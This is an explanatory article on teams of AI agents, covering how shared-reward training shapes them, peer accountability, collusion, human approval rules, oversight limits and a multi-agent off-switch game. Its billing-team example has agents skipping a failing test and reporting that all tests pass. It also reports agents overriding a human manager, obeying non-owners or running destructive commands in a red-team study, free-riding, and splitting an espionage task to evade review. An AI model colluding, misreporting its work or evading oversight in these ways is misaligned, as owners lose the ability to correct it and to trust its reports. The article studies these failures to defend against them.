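# Teams of AI agents working with people: analysing their training, keeping them accountable to one another, and detecting collusion

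## AI teams, shared goals, accountability and collusion

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, to work on a task over many steps. Companies now often give one job to a team, meaning several agents together with the people who set the goal and answer for the result. Teams bring problems that a single agent does not have. Developers may train the members on one joint score and then need to find out what they learned from it. When something goes wrong, somebody has to establish which agent did it. Agents can also collude by helping one another get around the task's rules.

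Suppose four AI agents maintain a shop owner's billing software. She reports that the software charges customers twice when they press the payment button twice, and she wants a fix by Friday. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the request into parts and assigns them to the other three, called subagents. A coding agent changes the program, a testing agent writes tests and runs them against the change, and a reviewing agent reads the change and the test results, then either approves the change or sends it back. The owner, who does not read code, gets a short report from the orchestrator and decides whether to release the new version. Her one written rule is that every test must run and pass before a release. She has forgotten to mention that her accountant imports the invoices into another program, which accepts only their current format.

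Developers can connect these agents in different ways. The documentation for the AI company Anthropic's coding tool distinguishes subagents, which a main agent starts and which return their results to it, from agent teams, whose members message one another directly and share a task list, though some subagents can message each other too. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* lists five arrangements and advises developers to start with the simplest that could work. The simplest of the five pairs an agent that produces work with one that checks it against explicit criteria. The choice of arrangement affects what the owner can find out. If everything passes through the orchestrator, a warning from the testing agent reaches her only if the orchestrator includes it in the report. If all four agents are peers, the testing agent can warn the coding agent directly, but anyone following the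 conversation must watch six pairs of agents instead of three.

### One goal, four partial views

All four agents work towards a payment button that charges once, but none of them sees the whole situation. Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) describe a similar team in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*. Its members share the brief, the accepted pieces of work and a short log of changes. Each agent keeps its scratchpad, to-do list and working guesses private, so that a wrong guess does not spread through the team. A shared goal means that the same outcome counts as success for every member, though members may know different things and disagree about the next step.

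The standard formal model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook that he revised in September 2026, defines it as a tuple:

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the billing team |
| :- | :- | :- |
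| $I$ | the agents | orchestrator, coding agent, testing agent, reviewing agent |
| $S$ | the possible states, that is, the true situation at each moment | the code with all its faults, the open tasks, the time left, what the owner needs |
| $A_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | edit a file, run a test, approve, reject, send a message |
| $T$ | the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | the chance that an edit repairs the button, or breaks refunds |
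| $R$ | the team reward, one number for the state and the joint action | for instance, the share of tests that pass, minus a charge for time |
| $O_i$ | the observations agent $i$ can receive | a ticket and two files for the coding agent; the change and a test report for the reviewing agent |
| $O$ | the probability of each set of observations, given the actions and the state they lead to | the chance that a test exposes a fault that is really there |
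| $H$ | the horizon, or number of steps | the limit on turns before the job ends |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much a fix on Friday is worth compared with one today |

At each step every agent chooses an action, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation and the team receives one reward. No agent can look up the state, so each acts on its history $h_i$, the record of what it has observed and done so far. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. Because the agents choose separately, the team's joint policy is a product, and training seeks the joint policy with the highest expected total reward:

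$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i \in I} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

In recent work that Amato reviews, an observation is the prompt that a language model receives and an action is its whole response. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) also counts messages between agents as part of the action. Telling the reviewing agent about a fault is then part of an action, and training on the team reward reinforces it only if it tends to raise that reward.

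The problem is hard because each agent sees only part of the state. If every agent could see all of it, standard methods for a single decision-maker would work. Suppose each agent has two possible actions and two possible observations, and the job lasts three steps. Each agent could then face seven different histories, which gives $2^7 = 128$ fixed policies, and four such agents have about 268 million joint policies. With a fourth step, the number exceeds $10^{18}$. We should therefore not expect a trained team of any realistic size to have found the best joint policy.

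The reward is a second difficulty. Chen and colleagues split the state into a part that the system can access and a hidden part held by the user, and their reward function takes only the accessible part as input. The accountant's invoice format belongs to the hidden part, so a fix that changes the format and breaks the import can still earn the billing team the full reward. The mathematics deals only with this reward, which is not the same as the owner's goal.

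The model also requires a single reward for the whole team. Amato points out that a method which rewards a manager and its workers differently is no longer a Dec-POMDP. If developers reward the testing agent for each fault it finds and the coding agent for each clean test run, the two agents' interests partly conflict. Many working systems fit the model loosely for another reason. Amato notes that in well-known frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, the agents share all their information, follow a procedure that people wrote by hand and optimise no reward. The model is a much better description of teams that developers train together than of teams they only prompt.

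### Holding agents to account

An agent is accountable when people can trace an act to it, it must explain the act, and consequences follow. Suppose refunds stop working on Monday, and people use the log to trace the problem to a check that the coding agent deleted the previous Thursday. The owner, or an engineer she trusts, asks the agent why it deleted the check and compares its answer with the log. She then takes away the agent's permission to delete checks. She needs an explanation as well as a good log, because the log entry looks the same whether the deletion was a sensible repair or a way to make a test pass.

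Collusion is harder to trace when agents have learned it. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) observe in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but that it is extraordinarily difficult to tell which weights or training episodes produced a collusive outcome. Penalties are also hard to enforce because an agent's identity is easy to change. A developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly and deploy it again at almost no cost, while the bad record stays with the old version.

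Accountability becomes mutual when the team's members also check and report one another. A peer report is a statement by one agent, to a person or a designated body, about another agent's conduct. For example, the testing agent might tell the owner that the coding agent removed a check. The main benefit is that the owner can learn things she would not see herself, since she reads a summary, while the testing agent was working on the same files when the check disappeared. But she now relies on an agent that shares a score with the one it reports, and a report that delays the release lowers that score for both.

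### Wanted coordination and collusion

Collusion has no single accepted definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes collusion in general as secretive cooperation at the expense of other parties, but uses "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Idowu and colleagues borrow a narrower definition from economics, in which several actors deviate from rules or norms in a coordinated way to gain an advantage at others' expense. The narrower definition is more useful for a team with a known owner and written rules, because a person can check each element. Here, agents therefore collude when they jointly depart from their rules or assigned goal to gain an advantage at others' expense. The agents that take part are called a coalition, which may be smaller than the team. Collusion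 is usually secret, but the definition does not require secrecy.

Suppose that on Thursday the testing agent finds that the new code stops double charges but also blocks refunds. It sends the coding agent a failing example, the coding agent fixes the fault, and the reviewing agent withholds approval until the test passes. The owner gets what she asked for, though she will never read many of the messages the agents exchanged.

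In the second version, the refund test fails and the deadline is close. The coding agent asks the testing agent to mark the test as skipped, and it does. The reviewing agent sees the mark and approves the change anyway. The orchestrator, which has no information about the skipped test, reports that all tests pass. The team receives its full reward, and the owner discovers the refund fault when the first customer requests a refund.

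The two Thursdays would be hard to tell apart by counting messages or measuring how readily the agents accommodated one another. But on the second, a rule is broken, the agents get a score they did not earn, and the owner is worse off. Idowu and colleagues call this general difficulty the boundary problem. They warn against solving it by penalising coordination itself, because agents could then become too cautious to cooperate when they should.

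The skipped test is a case of explicit collusion, because one agent asked and another complied. Agents need a channel for such requests, and it may be unsanctioned, meaning that the people in charge did not provide or allow it. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, agents used exploits that others had shared on a message board.

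Tacit collusion can arise without any agreement or request. For example, the billing team might develop it while training on thousands of jobs. If strict tests tended to lower the joint score, the testing agent would learn to write lenient ones. If rejections slowed the work, the reviewing agent would learn to approve whatever passed. The coding agent would then write code that lenient tests will pass. Each agent would have adjusted to the others' conduct, and a search of their messages would find no sign of collusion. A familiar example in markets is a pricing algorithm that learns to keep prices high alongside its rivals.

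Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction will stay clear for AI systems, whose communication can be very unlike human speech. Agents can also act alike because of a common cause. If all four members of the billing team are built on one base model, they may share a readiness to overlook a skipped test that none of them picked up from the others. The owner's loss is the same, but the remedy is probably different, because closing a communication channel would not remove a disposition the agents had from the start.

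### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues distinguish collusion from two other failures, miscoordination and conflict, by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives coincide. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fall short of the best result they could have reached together. In conflict, agents whose objectives only partly overlap reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want.

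Competent agents can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving practice, where drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The billing team would fail in the same way if the coding agent recorded prices in cents and the testing agent assumed whole dollars.

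According to the report, such failures should become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. That seems right where agents can talk, but skill may not be enough where they can't. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a game where it could take a guaranteed 5 points or try for 10 by using a light to signal "cat" or "dog" to a partner. The model reasoned that "on" would usually stand for the first option, but that it had no way to be sure. This reasoning was sensible, but the model lacked a convention, which a developer could have supplied in one line.

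Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because greater ability may make the outcome worse when the agents' objectives differ from what people want. In the billing team, conflict would arise from separate rewards. A testing agent rewarded for finding faults and a coding agent rewarded for closing tickets could send one change back and forth until Friday was over.

Their standard setting for collusion is a market, where agents ought to compete, but they add that it can also occur among agents whose interests agree, if the agents are "jointly misaligned". The billing team is an example of the second case, and it differs from a cartel in a way that matters for detection. A firm in a cartel can profit by secretly undercutting the others, so stable collusion requires members to watch for cheats and punish them, as Idowu and colleagues explain. Agents that share a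 single team reward cannot gain by defecting, so they do not need to police one another. Skipping the test may even be part of the joint policy with the highest reward.

### Aligned members, misaligned group

Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* argues that training each agent carefully is not enough, because a system of many agents can fail through poor coordination even if every one is aligned with human values. The company's alignment researchers expect very powerful AI to take this form, with many interacting instances, possibly of different models. Human societies use governance to counter similar failures, and the researchers suggest doing the same for agents, by restricting which actions an agent may take in which context or by rewarding conduct that benefits the group. They add that it might be feasible to learn this governance from observations,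 so that it adapts to new failures as they appear.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which has several authors from Anthropic, supplied the experiment that the argument lacked. The researchers gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents built on the same model. Ten tasks asked for business proposals in situations based on real enforcement cases, such as raising a regional bank's profits. The other two were for a software team much like the owner's, in which a project manager handed out tickets and coding agents approved one another's work. On average, the organisations did better on the business goal and worse on an ethics score, which for the proposals measured adherence to Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher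 on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but the difference was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed every refusal.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Subagents focused on their narrow part of the task and lost sight of constraints on the whole. When an agent in the consultancy refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Simple forms of review did not close the gap. Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist, and they built the software tasks so that no solution could satisfy both the business goal and the ethical one. Within those limits, the result supports Anthropic's argument. It doesn't fit neatly into the three failure types, because the agents shared a goal and worked together effectively, with no sign of a plot, but would have harmed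 people outside the group.

There is much less evidence for the second half of the proposal, that governance could be learned. Anthropic's text specifies no method. *Institutional AI* (2026) addresses a similar concern, that individually aligned agents can drift into collusion that audits of single agents do not reveal. It proposes a "governance graph" that sets out how to constrain a group through monitoring and incentives. For the billing team, a learned version might detect from past jobs that refund failures tend to follow skipped tests, and begin to require the owner's signature whenever a test is skipped. It could do so only if the log recorded the skip and somebody later connected the failure to it. The system could not learn from collusion that left no such trace.

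## Dividing work and responsibility between people and agents

The shop owner can prevent some of these failures by deciding, before the agents start, who sets the goal, who may change it, which actions need a person's approval first, where each agent should take a problem, and which person is responsible for the result.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, publishes guidance on these decisions for organisations that deploy agents. It issued version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May, after receiving comments from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, a legal commentary on the January version, compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

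### Who sets the goal and who may change it

In the billing team, the owner sets the goal, but others also have claims on how the agents behave. The company that supplies the model restricts what it will do, the engineer who installed the team chose its permissions, and the accountant depends on the invoice format. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the multi-principal alignment problem, where a principal is someone with a claim on an agent's behaviour. Deciding whose interests come first is partly a governance choice, which can't be settled by better engineering. One workable answer for this team is to let only the owner change the goal and only the engineer change permissions. The agents pass any request from the accountant to the owner.

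The agents then have to keep to that ranking when someone pressures them to abandon it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals when they correct it or shut it down, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. A stranger could redirect a submissive agent as easily as its owner could correct it.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) tested six agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a language model memory, tools and messaging accounts. Each agent had an owner with administrative control. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, mostly by sending them messages. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or ran destructive commands.

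In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash gave it a made-up password to keep secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually suggested resetting the whole account. She agreed, and confirmed when Ash asked again, so Ash went ahead and lost access to its own mail. Ash had sought approval for a drastic act, but from someone who was not its owner. A rule that irreversible acts need approval should therefore name who can give it, and the system must verify that person's identity by more than a display name.

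We cannot tell from the study how often such failures happen. The researchers were looking for single counterexamples, and they did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns that its agents are not meant to serve several users at once.

Agents can also take direction from other agents that have no authority to give it. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important cause of this deference. The billing team's rules should therefore state that an agent may not skip a test just because the coding agent asks it to or because other agents are doing so.

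### Which acts wait for approval

IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user chooses to add. For the billing team, that would cover releasing a version, deleting customer records and emailing customers. The owner should also require approval for skipping a test. The agents can read files and run tests without her approval.

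An IMDA case study describes how Dayos, an automation company, divided its own IT support work between an agent and people. It scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, the agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software.

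I have doubts about the first group. Resetting a password again does not undo what an impostor read in the meantime, and an audit two weeks later comes too late. The scheme also relies on the person who made the request to confirm it, which is the mistake Ash made. Dayos may verify identities in ways that the case study leaves out. The case study reports $121,000 a year saved in licence fees but no error rate, so it is evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but not much evidence of how safe the scheme is.

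Once the owner has set limits on what agents may do, software should enforce them where it can. IMDA prefers controls that block an action to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may forget or be persuaded to ignore. If the release tool will not run without the owner's signature, the coding agent cannot use it to release code unsigned, even if it forgets the rule. IMDA also recommends refusing actions by default when no supervisor is reachable or no policy covers a new kind of action. For example, if the owner is asleep, the release should wait until morning.

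Too many approval requests are also dangerous, because people stop reading them. Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's cases, lets its agent read files without approval, and an approval to edit files lasts for one session. Users can approve a type of command in advance, but the assistant can ask again if a later command of that type looks riskier.

### Escalation and the person who answers

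Each agent needs a named person or agent to report problems to, and another way to report them in case that recipient is part of the problem. The testing agent would normally report to the orchestrator, but it should also be able to write directly to the owner when a test has not run or when it needs her to settle a conflict with another agent.

An agent that has a way to escalate to a person may still not use it. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could carry out well-defined subtasks but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. The same agents kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to work independently, so an agent that asks many questions may still fail to escalate when it should. It is safer to tie escalation to events that software can detect, such as a skipped test, a change to a file format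 or repeated failures of the same tool.

Somebody must then answer for the result. IMDA warns that accountability becomes diffuse when several parties handle different stages of an agent's life. In the billing team, the engineer and the owner might each assume that the other had looked at the test results. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain the agents, and subject specialists check the text, but one role, the use case owner, remains accountable for making sure that people oversee the system properly. The shop could similarly make the engineer answerable for the test set-up and the owner for each release.

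IMDA also wants every agent to have its own verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Tying a subagent to its orchestrator is enough only if the orchestrator is tied to a person. These identities make it easier to trace an error to an agent.

The person who approves an action has to understand it. The owner does not read code, so her approval of a code change would mean little, but she is the best person to answer "Refunds do not work in this version. Release it anyway?" IMDA advises keeping requests short and stating the risk, and cautions that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it did. The test results in the request should therefore come straight from the program that runs the tests. On the second Thursday, those results would have shown her the skipped test.

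### What a joint plan requires

The rules so far cover when an agent should stop and whom it should ask. To work as a team, the members also need a shared plan. *Multi-Agent Systems* (Gal and Grosz, 2022) reviews research on groups that mix people with computer agents. The models of collaboration it describes define a team by its shared overarching goal. A self-driving car has to coordinate with the drivers around it, but they are not a team because they have no shared goal. This research also established that designers must build teamwork abilities into agents from the start, because they could not add them later.

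SharedPlans, a formal specification of teamwork from this line of research, requires members to have mutual belief about the plan as well as a common goal. Mutual belief means that each member believes the plan and believes that the others do too. Without it, the testing agent might skip a slow test because it expects the reviewing agent to notice and run it, while the reviewing agent assumes that a skipped test doesn't matter. Nobody then runs the test, even though both agents want a working payment button. Members must also be committed to one another's success. A coding agent with this commitment would tell the testing agent that it had renamed a function, because the tests would otherwise fail just for using the old name. For a language model, "belief" can simply mean the information it acts on, and "commitment" the help it reliably gives.

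Team members must also judge when to tell a partner something. Gal and Grosz give the example of a driver-assistance system that detects a traffic jam on a route the driver may or may not be taking. A warning could help, or it could distract the driver needlessly. With Ece Kamar, they identified a class of situations in which an agent needs to reason only about the partner's actions that interact with its own. Ofra Amir and colleagues built an algorithm that picks out the information most relevant to each team member. In a laboratory study, it led to higher productivity and lower perceived workload than standard approaches.

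The same idea applies to the accountant's invoice format, which the owner forgot to mention. Suppose it takes her two minutes to answer the question "Does any other program read these invoices?", and a broken import would take up five hours of her time. If her answer would prevent the breakage, the question is worth asking whenever the chance of such a program is above 2/300, or about 0.7%, so the coding agent should ask. But if 40 agents each sent her one such question an hour, she would need 80 minutes to answer each hour's questions.

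### How much a person can check

Reviewing what agents have done runs into the same shortage of time. Suppose 40 agents take 30 actions an hour each, and one person reads 60 of the 1,200 actions, or one a minute. She covers 5% of them. If a fault consists of a single action, she has a 5% chance of seeing it. If it is spread over ten actions and she reads a random sample, the chance that she sees at least one of the ten is

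$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

About 60% of the time, she sees no part of the fault. Some faults can be recognised only by reading two actions together, such as the removal of a check and the deletion of its test. Her chance of seeing at least two of the ten actions is only about 9%. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least one, she would have to read about 250 actions an hour, which would take more than four people working at her pace.

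The calculation also assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the 40% falls to 22%. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well for a while. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action, and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast responses may mean that they are approving without thinking. Both signs are ambiguous, since a careful reviewer would also have little to reject if the agents were good. A company could find out more by including some requests it knows to be faulty and counting how many the reviewer approves.

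She can choose which actions to check instead of sampling at random. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats when to apply limited human oversight as a problem in its own right. Suppose 36 of the 1,200 actions are irreversible and software can pick them out. She can read all 36 and spend her other 24 minutes on the remaining 1,164 actions. That seems the right choice for most companies, but it lowers her chance of seeing any part of a fault spread over ten ordinary actions from 40% to 19%. Such faults can be serious. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to split an espionage campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, which other Claude agents carried out.

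### When each agent accepts correction but the group does not

Approval works only if agents wait for it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows why a single agent might wait. If the agent is unsure whether an act would help or harm a person, it can gain by leaving the decision to her, because she can approve the act if it helps and switch the agent off if it harms. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the model to several agents and proves that agents that would each wait when alone may not wait when they are in a group.

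In the single-agent version, the agent can act, wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. The act has a true value $u$ to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The agent does not know $u$. It has only an estimate, a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The person knows $u$ but sometimes chooses badly, and the number $\beta$ measures how erratic she is. The agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

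$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The agent acts without asking if $\mu$ is above this range and switches itself off if $\mu$ is below it. With $\sigma = \beta = 1$, the limit is 0.5, and doubling $\beta$ halves it to 0.25. An agent that expects more random mistakes from its supervisor therefore has less reason to wait for her.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the group result with a firm that has two possible advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. A marketing manager can stop either campaign, but an agent can override her and launch. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, so the joint value is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to lose 0.48. Each cell below lists the value agent 1 expects, then the value agent 2 expects.

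| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Launch | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Scrap | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. The same is true of agent 2, so each is corrigible alone. But if agent 2 launches and agent 1 waits, the manager may run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Launching guarantees that 40% of the budget goes to the campaign agent 1 favours. Agent 1 expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting, so it launches. Agent 2 reasons in the same way. The only stable pair of choices is for both to override the manager, even though both expect a worse result than if they had both waited.

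In general, whether an agent waits depends on the difference its act makes once the other agent has acted. For agent 1, this difference is $z = f(u_1, u_2) - u_2$, where $f$ is the value of both acts together. Agent 1 waits only if $z$ meets the single-agent condition. If the values add up, $z$ equals $u_1$, so the other agent makes no difference and a group of corrigible agents is corrigible. In the advertising example, $z$ is $0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2$. Its mean is 0.38, down from the original 0.48, but its variance is only 0.32, so the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.16 and the agent no longer waits.

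This can happen even when the agents agree. Suppose both expect each act to be worth 0.4 alone, and the two together to be worth 0.15 more than the sum. If one agent acts, the other's act adds 0.55, just above the limit of 0.5, so the other prefers to act as well. Two changes to the same billing program will often be worth more or less together than the sum of their separate values, so the additive case is a poor guide to such teams.

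The proof rests on strong assumptions. The two agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, know each other's estimates and do not revise their own. The manager must also make mistakes, since the agents would lose nothing by waiting for a person who always chose correctly. The result is a proof rather than an experiment on language models, so it does not show how often real teams behave this way. Relaxing the assumptions could make the outcome better or worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations' cyber-defence agents for which waiting together is also stable, so agents that could talk might agree to do it. Talk alone would not be enough in the advertising example, because agent 1 expects 0.41 from breaking such an agreement and 0.39 from keeping it.

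The shop owner cannot read the code, so the assumption that the person knows the true value of each act fits her badly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption for a single agent and finds that even an agent assisting a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown when it has information the person lacks.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing teams so that the values of their acts roughly add up, or rewarding agents for waiting. A more direct remedy is to prevent agents from overriding the person, since the problem arises only if they can. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could run any command on their machines and edit their own instructions, so an approval rule in those instructions would have bound them only as long as they chose to follow it. The billing team's release tool should check for the owner's signature, and that check should run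 on a system that none of the four agents can change.

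## Analysing what a training regime rewards

A locked release tool limits what the billing agents can do, but their training affects what they try to do within that limit. In reinforcement learning, agents attempt many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If skipping a test raises the score, training reinforces skipping tests just as it would reinforce making a good repair.

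Anyone with a written description of a training regime can therefore predict many of its bad effects before seeing an agent at work. Five questions are enough:

1. Which agents does the training change? It may be all of them or only one.
2. What does each agent see when it acts?
3. What does the score measure?
4. How does the regime divide the score among the agents?
5. Given those answers, what could an agent do that would raise its score but that the owner would object to?

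Suppose the regime for the billing team changes all four agents, shows each one only its own files and messages, scores the share of completed tests that pass, and gives every agent the full score. The testing agent can then raise everyone's score by skipping a test that would fail, because skipped tests do not count. The developers could count skipped tests as failures, but they would then have to answer the last question again, because the testing agent could gain by writing a test that always passes.

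### How a team learns from its score

Teams of agents usually have centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use information from every agent, including things that no single agent sees. Once the team is at work, each agent acts only on its own observations. The training program for the billing team could compare whole jobs using all the files and messages, while the reviewing agent would still see only the change and the test report.

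One way to use the central information is to train a critic, a second model that estimates how well the team is likely to do from a given situation. Qiu and colleagues used a central critic for their writing and coding team. Critics are expensive for large language models and can make training unstable, so many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead. The team attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. *Dr. MAS* (2026) gives the calculation for a team. If attempt $i$ out of $N$ earns the score $R^i$, its advantage is

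$$A^i = \frac{R^i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score of the $N$ attempts and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Every output in the attempt receives this advantage, whichever agent produced it. A positive advantage makes the output more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the billing team attempts the payment fix four times and scores 90, 70, 70 and 50. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is about 14.1, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the testing agent skipped the refund test in the best attempt, the skip gets an advantage of 1.41, as do the orchestrator's clear instructions, the coding agent's good repair and the reviewing agent's careless approval.

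In 2025 Liu and colleagues introduced a version for teams, Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization (MAGRPO). As *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes it, the agents make each attempt together, are scored as a team, and all learn from the same advantage, without a central critic. *History Matters* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues used it for multi-turn writing and coding tasks. *DecArena* (2026) trains teams on a similar principle, with eight complete attempts at each task and 20 rounds of training. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point, which limits how quickly any habit can take hold.

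Comparing attempts is less fair for a team than for a single agent. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that attempts at one task diverge as the agents respond to one another, so the same agent may face a different prompt in each. The reviewing agent might receive sound code in one attempt and broken code in another. GRPO would still compare the two attempts as if the reviewer had faced the same prompt in both, and could penalise the reviewer for what the coding agent wrote.

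It also matters whether the agents share a model. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) distinguishes training one model that plays every role from training a separate model for each role. If one model plays all four roles in the billing team, what it learns in one role can affect how it acts in the others. For example, if it learns to cut corners as the coding agent, it might also cut corners when it reviews code.

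*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and Guo, 2025) describes another method, which scores the discussion as well as the answer. Several language models answer a question independently and then discuss it over several turns. A verifier scores the correctness of the answer and adds incentives for correcting and persuading others. Park and colleagues found that training the models individually was not enough to make them collaborate well, while training them together improved their joint results, including in subject areas that the training had not covered. But the incentive to persuade could also teach an agent to win arguments it should lose. Scoring correctness works against that, but only to the extent that the verifier can recognise wrong answers.

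### One reward for everyone

Training can produce free-riding among agents that share a reward, even though they have no private reason to shirk. Each agent receives credit for its colleagues' work even when it contributed nothing.

Suppose careful testing adds 10 points to the billing team's score, and everything else the agents do makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 20. In a group of eight attempts, the testing agent is careful in four and careless in four. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 14 points, which is larger than the 10-point effect. In about one group in four, the careless attempts will score higher on average, and training will reinforce carelessness. These errors average out over many groups, but that may take a long time when the contribution is small.

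In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found "lazy agents" in ReMA, a system for solving mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors progress, and another carries out the steps. Both use the same model with different instructions, and every turn receives credit for the final result. After training, the second agent often gave a blank response or copied what the planner had written.

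To measure this, the researchers blocked the model from attending to one agent's step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4% after training. That is a difference of only three problems, so the loss of influence is much better evidence of laziness than the lower score. An instruction not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6% but did not restore the second agent's influence.

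Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the learning signal for each attempt by its number of turns to keep long attempts from dominating. If one successful attempt takes two turns and another takes six, each turn in the shorter one gets three times the weight, other things being equal. Copying the planner ends the exchange sooner, and early in training the lazy attempts had fewer turns. They also say the formula penalises the shorter attempt less when both fail. That looks like a mistake, because the division gives each turn of a short failure more of the penalty. If so, only the successful attempts would create pressure towards short exchanges.

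The trained team scored lower on average across seven mathematics benchmarks than a single agent trained in a similar way. With a model of 7 billion parameters, the team scored 51.97% and the single agent 55.08%. With 14 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, at 57.24% against 58.05%. The trained team's average was slightly higher than an untrained team's, so a developer who compared only the two teams could have missed that the single agent did better.

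Training on a shared reward can also teach agents to defer to one another. Suppose a subagent can either follow an instruction at once or check it first, which costs the team one point in lost time. If a fraction $q$ of the instructions are bad, and following a bad one costs $c$ points, checking pays only when

$$qc > 1$$

If one instruction in a thousand is bad and following it loses 100 points, following every instruction loses an average of 0.1 points per instruction. Checking loses 1 point per instruction, so training favours following instructions without checking. If the score does not include the harm, $c$ is zero and checking always lowers the score.

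OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals as separate problems, and traces only the communication to multi-agent training. This is narrower than the explanation of the attack on Hugging Face that the Cooperative AI Foundation attributes to OpenAI, which blames subagent training for this kind of deference.

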